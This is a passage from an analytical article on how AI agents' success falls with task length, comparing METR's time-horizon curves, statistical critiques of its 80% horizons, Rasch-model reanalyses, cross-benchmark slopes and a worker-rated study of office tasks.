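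averaged slope = s / √(1 + 0.35 × v²)

The numbers in this example are close to those in METR's data. If the slope for typical tasks were 1 per doubling of human time, Moss's spread of 2.2 doublings would also be 2.2 log-odds units, and the averaged slope would be 0.6. The slope that best fits all systems using human time alone is about the same. So we should expect the fairly gradual decline in METR's curves if AI systems fail more sharply than that on tasks of matched difficulty and the suite mixes easy and hard tasks at every length.

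But the averaged curve alone can't establish this. A steep decline on tasks of varied difficulty can produce the same curve as a gradual decline on tasks of uniform difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this result, that the averaged curve sets only a lower limit on the steepness for a single task. In one of Zhao's simulations, the tasks varied in difficulty and the true steepness was 1, but a curve fitted to the pooled results had a steepness of 0.53.

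### The dispute over 80% horizons

Typical and average success agree at 50%, because easy and hard tasks cancel out there, but they differ at 80%. In Moss's model, the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was 21 minutes for typical success and 0.8 minutes for average success. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting typical success, and that its 80% horizons overstated what systems can do by roughly a factor of ten.

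Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied under the post that METR's method is closer to measuring average success. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty for that length. Barry agreed. A curve that leaves out the spread in difficulty is still fitted to the pooled success rates, so the spread makes the curve shallower. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures typical success, but doubted that a logistic curve could capture the average properly without averaging over the spread explicitly, and thought METR's number might measure neither typical nor average success.

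Kwa also pointed out that the results were far apart. For the system Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on average, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that also averages over differences in difficulty. Its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's average was shorter than METR's. Barry added that most of the differences were within the margins of error and that some came from the choice of data, because the model's 50% horizons were often higher too.

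Barry guesses that the two Bayesian models disagree because they treat the human times differently. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them, and the rest had estimates. Moss's model treats all times as exact, so any error in an estimate looks like a difference in difficulty. Barry handled estimated and measured times separately and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times.

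This can explain only part of the gap, because spread in difficulty can lower an 80% horizon by only a limited amount. The reduction is largest for a system that solves every task below some level of difficulty and none above it, so that its 50% and 80% horizons on typical tasks are the same. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, this system solves 80% of tasks when their average difficulty is 0.84 standard deviations below that level. With Moss's spread, those tasks are 3.7 times shorter than the system's horizon on typical tasks. An 80% horizon of 110 minutes on typical tasks could therefore fall to 30 minutes, but not to 5.

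The rest presumably comes from discrimination, which Moss's model also allows to vary between tasks. When a task's discrimination is close to zero, every system has about an even chance on it, however easy it is. A modest share of such tasks would pull average success below 80% even for very short tasks. Barry made the related point that a model with a discrimination for each task has to average over the discriminations too.

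LOESS, one of the smoothing methods that Barry tested in March, also provides a more direct check because it needs no assumption about the spread in difficulty. The figures in Barry's note for METR imply that the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 67 minutes with LOESS, compared with 70 minutes with METR's own curve. If average success fell below 80% at a tenth of METR's figure, the LOESS curve should show it. A tenfold overstatement is therefore unlikely, at least for tasks like METR's.

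METR's data can hardly rule out Barry's longer horizons. In a January note for METR, Kwa wrote that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for Opus 4.5.

The critics and METR also don't know how much of the spread is real. Kwa separated noise in the human times from real differences between tasks that take people equally long. An analyst should remove the noise but keep the differences, since users will encounter them in practice. Barry's estimates of timing error suggest that noise would make up about a quarter of the variance in Moss's departures for tasks that one person timed, and just under half for tasks with an estimated time. In the March note, Barry thought that correcting for the noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 50%.

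Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later added a model of timing errors to Moss's analysis. People's times on the same task included more extreme values, mostly slow ones, than a lognormal distribution would predict. The results changed little when Korenblit assumed larger errors in the estimated times. Moss had predicted that with so few timings per task, prior assumptions would largely determine the answer. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons in general.

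The dispute matters less for forecasts than for present use. In the version of Moss's model with steady exponential growth, horizons double every 4.3 months, so a gap of more than twentyfold in current ability amounts to a delay of 20 months. Systems would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029 by the typical measure and in October 2030 by the average.

### One conversion from human time to difficulty

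Moss assumed that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time a task takes humans. In an analysis published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated a single conversion from human time to difficulty for all the AI systems.

Their first model is

log-odds of success = s × (θ − f(log₂ t))

Every system has its own ability θ, and all systems share the slope s. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that never turns downwards, so longer tasks can be harder or equally hard, but not easier. Barry had tried splines for METR without success, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because each system had a separate one. The shape of a shared spline can be estimated from the results of all 26 systems.

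The second model gives every task a difficulty of its own:

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Similar tasks share a family effect, so a system's unexpected failures on ten near-identical tasks don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Both effects can change in size with task length. This is a Rasch model, and psychometricians call it explanatory because it uses known features of the items, here human time and family, to explain their difficulty. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the predicted success over the spread of difficulties at each length, so their horizons describe average success in Moss's sense.

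They compared both models with the shared-slope logistic curve, which had already outperformed METR's separate slopes. They split the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. They then scored the predictions with four proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can't improve their expected score by misstating a probability. Two of these, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, measured general error. The other two evaluated the horizons themselves. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. An estimate therefore collects many large penalties if it is too long and many small ones if it is too short.

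Nguyen and Fithian calculated each of the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families. Both of their models scored better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 resulting tests. The tests use the same data, so they are far from independent, and for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the three curves almost coincide.

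This kind of scoring could also help with the dispute over 80% horizons, because it rewards the right horizon whatever statistical model produced it. Nguyen and Fithian compared only METR's two models and their own, so Moss's figures have not yet been scored this way.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The gain comes from a flat stretch in the conversion between human time and difficulty. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes.

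Progress through this range is therefore easier than it looks on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes requires a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizon estimates for several systems in this range fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

The kink also affects how we should read a slope. A system's log-odds of success fall by s × f, so its success curve steepens and flattens with f. METR's tasks cover about 16 doublings of human time, and the flat stretch takes up nearly 4 of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the slope is zero from 2 to 30 minutes and 0.8 per doubling everywhere else. The average slope over the whole range is then 0.6, the same as in the shared-slope curve.

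| 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a slope of 0.6 throughout | 80% horizon with a flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 1 minute 12 seconds |

The system with a one-hour horizon has a 69% chance of success on both 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so it reaches 80% only on tasks of about a minute. The real conversion is not perfectly flat and has no sharp corners, which makes the effect milder. Still, a single slope of 0.6 overestimates the weaker system's reliability and underestimates the stronger one's, even though both follow the same curve.

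*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time. It fitted a two-parameter model to an earlier set of 170 METR tasks together with four other benchmarks. Each unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variance. The relationship could still have a local kink, because tasks lasting seconds and tasks lasting many hours largely determine how well a straight line fits. *BRIDGE* also reduced each system's repeated attempts at a task to a single pass or fail.

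Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes still differ in difficulty, and in the Rasch model every system's success falls with difficulty at the usual rate. Success looks flat across this range because human time sorts these tasks poorly by difficulty, not because ability stops mattering. With a better predictor of difficulty, the same results might show a steep decline.

### What repeated attempts add

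When a system attempts the same METR task several times, the attempts all pass or all fail more often than the logistic curve predicts. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded at the curve's rate for the task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length explain some of the excess, since a system tends to fail every attempt at a task that is hard for its length. Outcomes also depend on the match between system and task, because one system may be able to use a tool that another of equal ability can't. Nguyen and Fithian therefore allow a system's repeated attempts at a task to be correlated even after accounting for the task's difficulty, so eight identical outcomes count as much less evidence than eight independent ones would.

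Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data, which found that tasks must be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for a system to succeed four times in a row half the time. If attempts were independent and the slope were 0.6, tasks would have to be nearly 7 times shorter. Retrying is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests, and a system that has solved a task once is fairly likely to solve it again.

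Zhao used this agreement between attempts to estimate how steeply success on a single task would fall if the task grew longer while staying equally difficult for its length. Zhao then compared that decline with the one expected from a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. In the main analysis of METR's newer data, nine of the ten strongest systems declined more steeply than a constant risk would predict. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian allow it to change. The result is at best weak evidence that single-task curves are steep, though it agrees with the arithmetic on mixed difficulty.

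### Ability expressed in minutes

The Rasch model also estimates an ability for each system without converting difficulty back into human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to fit on METR's chart, choosing the two constants that gave the best match. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model.

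This happens even though METR's curve ignores the kink and the Rasch model includes it, because a system's ability depends on its results across the whole suite and the flat stretch covers only part of the range. A straight-line conversion was accurate enough to recover the abilities but not to convert them into minutes. METR's horizon therefore measures ability very well, but its units are somewhat misleading. A 10-minute horizon correctly ranks a system above one with a 5-minute horizon, but the system's success rate on 10-minute tasks may not be 50%.

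Local errors in the time scale affect slopes more than ability estimates. They have little effect on ability because it is estimated from all the tasks together. A slope measures how success changes along the scale, so distortion in any part of the scale changes the slope directly.

### Testing a measure of difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks for any outside measure of difficulty, such as human time. The first, predictiveness, is whether the measure predicts how hard the tasks are for AI. The second, comparability, is whether the same step along the measure means the same change in difficulty everywhere.

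Both checks use a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. For predictiveness, Nguyen and Fithian add a reference line at which human time would explain half the variance in difficulty. This line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. Where the fitted conversion is at least that steep, human time predicts difficulty reasonably well. For comparability, they check whether the conversion is equally steep throughout. On METR's suite as a whole, human time passes the predictiveness check, but it fails for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. It also fails the comparability check, because the conversion is less steep in that range than elsewhere.

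Another plot shows each successive AI system's chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and 1 hour. If human time predicts success well, the lines for different lengths are well separated. In METR's data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, on tasks of any length.

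Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours there may be another kink, where difficulty starts to rise faster or slower with task length, and that a straight-line model would not reveal it. A change in slope on METR's newer suite, which has longer tasks, could therefore come from the conversion of human time to difficulty, and not only from the systems or from errors in the human times.

Human time can also fail these checks in other kinds of work, including office tasks that workers rated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer software, compares estimated human time with AI agents' performance. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than 2 hours, 76% were hard for the agents, compared with 57% of tasks that take 30 minutes to 2 hours and 44% of tasks under 30 minutes. Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the agents, because even short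 tasks required a lot of looking at the screen and clicking in the right place. A curve of success against human time would look gradual here, in large part because human time is a poor guide to how hard the short tasks are for agents.

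## Slopes compared across coding, mathematics, science and video benchmarks

The slope of 0.6 per doubling describes METR's software tasks, and other kinds of work might have steeper or shallower curves. The most direct comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* by Kwa and Cheng (July 2025). They took nine existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long the questions take people, and fitted METR's logistic curve to published scores, running almost no new tests.

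The scores are now out of date. The best systems then had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, contest mathematics and science questions, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when operating a computer through its screen. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of one of those computer-use benchmarks. The slopes may remain accurate for longer, since METR found that weak and strong systems had similar slopes on its own tasks, competitive programming and contest mathematics.

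### Fitting a slope to published scores

METR's curve has two unknowns for each system, the 50% horizon and the slope, so an analyst needs scores on at least two groups of tasks of different lengths. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. If a system solves 88% of problems that take people 8 minutes and 50% of problems that take 40 minutes, its log-odds of success fall from 2 to 0 over 2.3 doublings of task length, a slope of about 0.86. METR estimated both unknowns from all of a system's scores at once and added a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions.

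Many leaderboards publish only a total score, which is compatible with any slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and solved for the horizon. Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified shows how much depends on that assumption. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. If every task took exactly that long, a score of 83.5% would imply these horizons:

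| Assumed slope per doubling | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 minutes |
| 0.6 | 13 minutes |
| 1.2 | 5 minutes |

Assuming a slope of 0.6 also distorts trends. If the true slope is steeper, weak systems get horizons that are too short and strong systems get horizons that are too long, so progress looks too fast. METR saw this when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where OpenAI's o4-mini had a high total score and got a much longer horizon than the separate scores supported. If the true slope is shallower, progress should look too slow. METR presents GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the opposite case to LiveCodeBench, although it writes that the shortcut made progress look too fast there too. On METR's own tasks, where 0.6 is about right, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

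METR assumed a slope for computer use rather than measuring one, but noted that two benchmarks from the same domain can give a rough estimate. OSWorld now has a successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, whose median task is about 48 times as long. Opus 4.8 completes 20.6% of its tasks. The fall from 83.5% on the original to 20.6%, over 5.6 doublings in task length, gives a slope of 0.53, close to the one METR assumed.

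However, the new tasks also deliberately include hidden information, conflicting records and screens that change while the agent is working, so length probably explains only part of the drop between the two benchmarks. Within the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no system completed any task over 163 minutes. The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so each time band contains few.

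### The 0.25 rule

METR considers time horizons meaningless for a benchmark if more than half the systems tested on it have slopes below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling raises the odds of failure by only 28%, compared with 82% at a slope of 0.6. With the 0.25 slope, tasks would have to become about 2,200 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%.

When the curve is this shallow, a small error in the score changes the horizon a lot. Near 50%, five percentage points are worth about 0.2 units of log-odds. An error of that size changes the horizon by about 26% if the slope is 0.6, by 74% if it is 0.25, and by a factor of 16 if it is 0.05. The exact limit of 0.25 is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because the formula produces a horizon in minutes however weak the relationship is.

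### Programming problems, videos and freelance jobs

LiveCodeBench had a much steeper slope than METR's own tasks. METR had assumed that hard LiveCodeBench problems take people 5 times as long as easy ones, but calculated that they would have to take about 40 times as long for the two slopes to be equal. At the slope of METR's tasks, 0.6 per doubling, a 40-fold increase (5.3 doublings) lowers the log-odds of success by 3.2. The same drop over a fivefold increase (2.3 doublings) implies a slope of about 1.4. At that slope, success falls from 80% to 20% as problems become 4 times longer, compared with 25 times longer on METR's own tasks.

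The time scale is the weak point. The assumed times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes are roughly how long similar problems took Kwa while preparing for job interviews. METR also didn't adjust these times for failed attempts. It did so for contest mathematics, where it counted the total time a series of people would spend until one succeeded. For practice papers modelled on the AIME, an American school contest, Kwa assumed that the longest question takes 5 times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant's success rate falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. Dividing time by success rate stretches the fivefold range to 49-fold, which makes the measured slope less than half as steep.

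The same adjustment could make LiveCodeBench look much less exceptional. If people solve nearly all the easy problems but only a fifth of the hard ones, the hard ones count as taking 25 times as long as the easy ones, and the slope falls from 1.4 to about 0.7. The ranking of these benchmarks by steepness therefore depends heavily on how METR estimated human time for each one.

Video questions had the shallowest curves. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last 1 and 45 minutes, respectively, the slope is about 0.15, below METR's limit. METR estimated that the model's success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, systems usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

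SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs that measures difficulty by price. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need the same skills as other software benchmarks where human time predicts success well. Price presumably also depends on the client's budget and urgency. Software work can therefore have a slope of 0.6 against human time and almost none against price. Because a slope depends on both the tasks and the measure of difficulty, a flat curve on SWE-Lancer doesn't mean that o1 performs equally well on easy and hard software jobs.

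### Do longer tasks fail because they have more steps?

METR suggests that the time a task takes humans predicts failure when longer tasks require more steps, each of which can go wrong. If every step has the same chance of failure, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, so successive doublings reduce 90% to 81%, 66% and 43%. The log-odds of success fall by at least 0.69 per doubling, and by about 0.96 near the 50% point. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length would make the slope shallower, so METR's measured slope of 0.6 is compatible with this explanation.

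On this account, video is different because a question usually concerns a few moments, however long the video is. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between success and length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a question requires. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. In log-odds, the slope is about 0.03, and at most 0.08.

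This fits the explanation but barely tests it, because nobody counted the steps. Watching ten relevant minutes may take no more reasoning than watching one. METR also had no data on how long people take to answer, and people who can skip through a video need far less time than its full length.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants that handle images as well as text, provides better evidence because it measures task length by counting the actions in a reference solution. Eight models attempted 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, average success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest task to the longest (95% confidence interval: 29 to 58). Because this comparison is within families, the drop can't be explained by longer tasks belonging to harder families. Longer tasks could still be harder in other ways, and *InteractiveWorld* warns that the result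 doesn't prove that length causes failure. It also rescales length from 0 to 1 within each family, so the result can't be converted into a drop per doubling of length.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested the constant-risk formula directly. They used 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. For each problem, they used the average time of the five fastest human solvers as the human time. The strongest systems in April 2026 had horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Using such fast solvers shortens the horizons, but it doesn't affect the slope if every problem's time is shortened by the same factor.

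After Holmes and Schmitt grouped the problems by length, the constant-risk formula typically explained 92% of the variation in a system's success. They call this moderate support because grouping removes much of the scatter. If the formula is right, the slope near 50% is about 0.96, steeper than on METR's tasks. But Holmes and Schmitt note that a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one correct mathematical simplification rather than completing a long series of steps without errors, so the formula could fit even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

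In a controlled experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The 24-step tasks were the first halves of the 48-step tasks, so the early steps were identical. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48.

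Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A risk that simply accumulates from step to step can't explain the loss, because the 24 steps were identical. When Zhao gave the model the correct intermediate result and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the error rate fell back to about that of a short task. A second open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lost even more when tasks grew from 48 to 96 steps, and the lists accounted for about half of that loss.

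Longer tasks can fail more often both because they have more steps and because each step becomes less reliable. This would make the success curve steeper than if the risk of failure at each step stayed constant. Zhao tested only two fairly small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown.

The number of steps doesn't fully explain the slope of the steepest benchmark either. METR suspects that hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than length. A hard problem may depend on an idea that a weaker system never produces. The number of steps seems to be a good explanation for moderate slopes like those on METR's software tasks, but a slope of 1.4, if it is real, probably has another cause as well.

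### Two reasons for a flat curve

A success curve can be flat because the system handles long tasks nearly as well as short ones, or because length is a poor measure of difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the slope was steep for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and shallow for Google's much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time humans took therefore predicted difficulty for the weaker model, but this relationship weakened as the benchmark approached saturation.

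Near saturation, a few faulty questions can flatten the curve. For example, two systems might both have a true slope of 0.6, but if the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, correct answers to those questions count as failures.

| System | Score on 15-minute questions | Score on 60-minute questions | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 61% | 34% | 0.57 |
| Stronger | 93% | 90% | 0.24 |

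The same faulty questions barely change the weaker system's slope but push the stronger system's slope below METR's limit. METR proposed an item response theory (IRT) analysis of GPQA Diamond to find out whether wrong answers in the key explained the shallow slope of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. Slopes on GPQA Diamond would be noisy even without such errors, because the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of human times.

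The level of a flat curve helps to distinguish the two causes. GPT-4o-mini got about half of the CG-Bench questions wrong however little footage they required, so its flat curve reflects failures unrelated to length more than an ability to cope with long videos. A system that scores 95% at every length is a better candidate for robust ability, though only over the range of lengths tested.

An analyst with results from several systems can also estimate the difficulty of each question. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that if these difficulties vary widely but show no trend with length, either difficulty is hard to predict or the analyst hasn't found the right predictor. They add that a single difficulty scale can still be useful when human time predicts difficulty poorly. Ordering video questions by estimated difficulty might reveal a steep success curve, as with METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

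### BRIDGE: difficulty estimated across five benchmarks

*BRIDGE* takes this approach, with METR's timed tasks to convert its estimated difficulties into human time. Besides those tasks, Liu and colleagues used:

- 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified
- 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, each counted as three tasks (a valid entry, an above-median score and a medal)
- professional tasks from GDPval, graded by Google's Gemini 3 Pro
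- security challenges from Cybench that at least one system had solved

The data covered 51% of the possible pairs of system and task.

The conversion worked fairly well on tasks that Liu and colleagues hadn't used to calibrate it. On Cybench, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the time taken by the first person or team to solve the challenge, although the predictions explained only 45% of the variance. On SWE-bench Verified, predicted times rose with the broad time bands that human annotators had assigned.

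Liu and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every 6 months, much slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. They call this independent confirmation of METR's original trend, but it is only partly independent because the conversion into human time comes from METR's data. The best systems of late 2025 had horizons of about 2 hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.9 per doubling. This is steeper than METR's 0.6, as we would expect, because *BRIDGE* orders tasks by estimated difficulty, so tasks that are unusually hard for their length no longer flatten the curve.

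The two-parameter model in *BRIDGE* has no separate slope for each system, so differences in steepness come from the tasks. Liu and colleagues found steeper curves on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval. METR's tasks separate stronger systems from weaker ones more sharply than GDPval's do, with discrimination of 3.92 compared with 1.10, or about 3.3 compared with 0.9 per doubling of the predicted human time.

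Even as a comparison of tasks, this gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues counted a system as successful on a METR task if it passed at least half of its attempts, which exaggerates differences between systems. With eight independent attempts, a system with a 27% chance of passing each one would be counted as successful 14% of the time, and a system with a 73% chance would be 96% of the time, so a difference of 2 in log-odds becomes a difference of 5. The real effect is smaller because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

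GDPval has the opposite problem, because its AI grader had no expert answers to compare with the systems' work, and random grading errors would lower discrimination. Few if any systems attempted both METR's tasks and GDPval, so their difficulties have to be compared through the other benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues removed half the data, the rankings of tasks by difficulty and systems by ability hardly changed, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. They reported no such check for discrimination, the parameter that matters for steepness.

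## Office and professional work judged by workers

GDPval's professional tasks did not separate strong AI systems from weak ones well in *BRIDGE*, possibly because the AI grader that scored them made errors. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) instead had people who do such work judge the answers. Their research group, MIT FutureTech, published the first results in March 2026 and a larger version in July, with 60,845 ratings of 41 AI models on more than 6,000 tasks. The models' log-odds of success fell by only about 0.08 with each doubling of the time a task takes a human, compared with 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

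### From job descriptions to ratings

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 classified 11,768 of 18,786 task descriptions as ones where a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each of these into concrete examples of about 150 words. Each example had to contain all the necessary information and require only text as output. In one five-minute example, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must split a table's bill three ways, with two tax rates and a happy-hour discount. In a one-week example, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm.

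The models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. American workers with at least six months in the occupation then judged five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means minimally sufficient without any edits, an 8 means average quality and a 9 means superior. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success. They discarded about a third of the data from the first months because of failed attention checks, repetitive answers and similar problems.

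The workers also estimated how long the example would take a person. In the March data the median was 2.5 hours, and 80% of the estimates were between 25 minutes and 30 hours.

### A slope of 0.08 per doubling

The curve that best fits all the July ratings, with human time t in minutes, is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.017. From a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of 6.6 percentage points. A doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the log-odds fall by 0.08 each time task length doubles. That is about a third of 0.25, the slope below which METR considers time horizons meaningless.

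The next table compares this curve with one that has METR's slope and the same success rate on one-hour tasks.

| Human time | Slope of 0.08 per doubling | Slope of 0.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

On the fitted curve, the 50% time horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% time horizon is under 3 seconds. Nearly all the tasks fall between these two lengths. Small changes in the quality standard also change the horizon a lot. In the March version, the best models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient answers, but only nine minutes for answers of average quality.

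### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues present the flat curve as evidence about how automation will arrive. They liken METR's results to a crashing wave. When the success curve is steep, progress shifts it towards longer tasks, and tasks near the limit of what AI can do quickly go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. When the curve is flat, the same progress raises success a little on short and long tasks alike, which they liken to a rising tide. Automation would then be less likely to surprise workers.

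How quickly success rises on tasks of a given length depends on the slope and the pace of progress. The yearly gain in log-odds is the slope per doubling multiplied by the number of times the horizon doubles in a year. With METR's slope of 0.6 and a doubling every four months, roughly the pace from 2024, the gain is 1.8 a year. Even then, success on tasks of a fixed length takes about 2.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. In the worker study, the best models gained 0.41 a year, so the same rise would take almost 11 years.

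The claim about surprise doesn't follow from the flat curve. Suppose a model either can or can't do a given task, and each new release adds another batch of tasks that AI can do, spread evenly across all lengths. Average success would be the same at every length and would rise gradually from year to year. But a worker whose task was in the latest batch would see AI go from useless to competent with a single release. Ruling this out would require following individual tasks through successive models. The study is poorly suited to that, because each example has only five ratings, all from one person.

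Mertens and colleagues compare older and newer models within groups of occupations and find that the models improved by similar amounts in most groups. This is some evidence against AI suddenly becoming able to do a whole profession's work, but the groups are very broad (one is "Management").

### Do job families differ in steepness?

The March version, based on 17,205 ratings, gives a separate slope for each of O*NET's 22 job families. Ten of these slopes follow, each per tenfold increase in human time. A negative slope means that success rose with task length.

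| Job family | Ratings | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Management | 1,920 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Legal | 250 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
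| Food preparation and serving | 835 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Protective service | 210 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 40 | −0.72 | 0.79 |

Mertens and colleagues write that the slopes differ sharply between families, noting that about a quarter of the slopes are significantly different from zero and the rest are not. This difference in significance doesn't show that the families differ from each other. The 95% confidence interval for legal work runs from −0.59 to 0.67, which includes the estimates for all but two of the other families.

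The evidence that job families differ in steepness is weak. A standard check is to measure how far each family's slope lies from the weighted average, here 0.23, in units of that slope's standard error. The squares of these distances add up to about 22.5 over the 22 families, and chance alone would produce about 21 if every family had the same true slope. Only personal care and service is more than two standard errors from the average, and in a set of 22 there is about a one in five chance of an outlier that extreme.

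Job families differ more clearly in how often the models succeed. The success rate was 53% in management and 63% in office and administrative support, each based on about 1,900 ratings or more. The curves for different kinds of work may therefore differ in height but have similar slopes.

The computer and mathematical family is the closest to METR's tasks, yet its slope is as flat as the other families', at 0.08 per doubling, with a confidence interval that extends up to about 0.13. The difference from METR's results therefore probably comes more from how the two studies pose tasks, time them or judge the results than from the difference between programming and office work.

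### Newer models and larger models

The July data also show what happens to the curve as models improve. Mertens and colleagues compared models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with smaller ones, and models from 2025 with older ones. Their fitted curves predict these success rates:

| Models | 10-minute tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 63% | 50% |
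| Larger | 73% | 55% |
| Older | 63% | 47% |
| Newer | 71% | 56% |

Newer models improve on older ones by about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Larger models outperform smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, so their performance falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The slope is 0.07 per doubling of task length for the smaller models and 0.10 for the larger ones. When Mertens and colleagues accounted for model size and age together, the difference in slope between larger and smaller models was four times its standard error, while the slopes of newer and older models remained indistinguishable.

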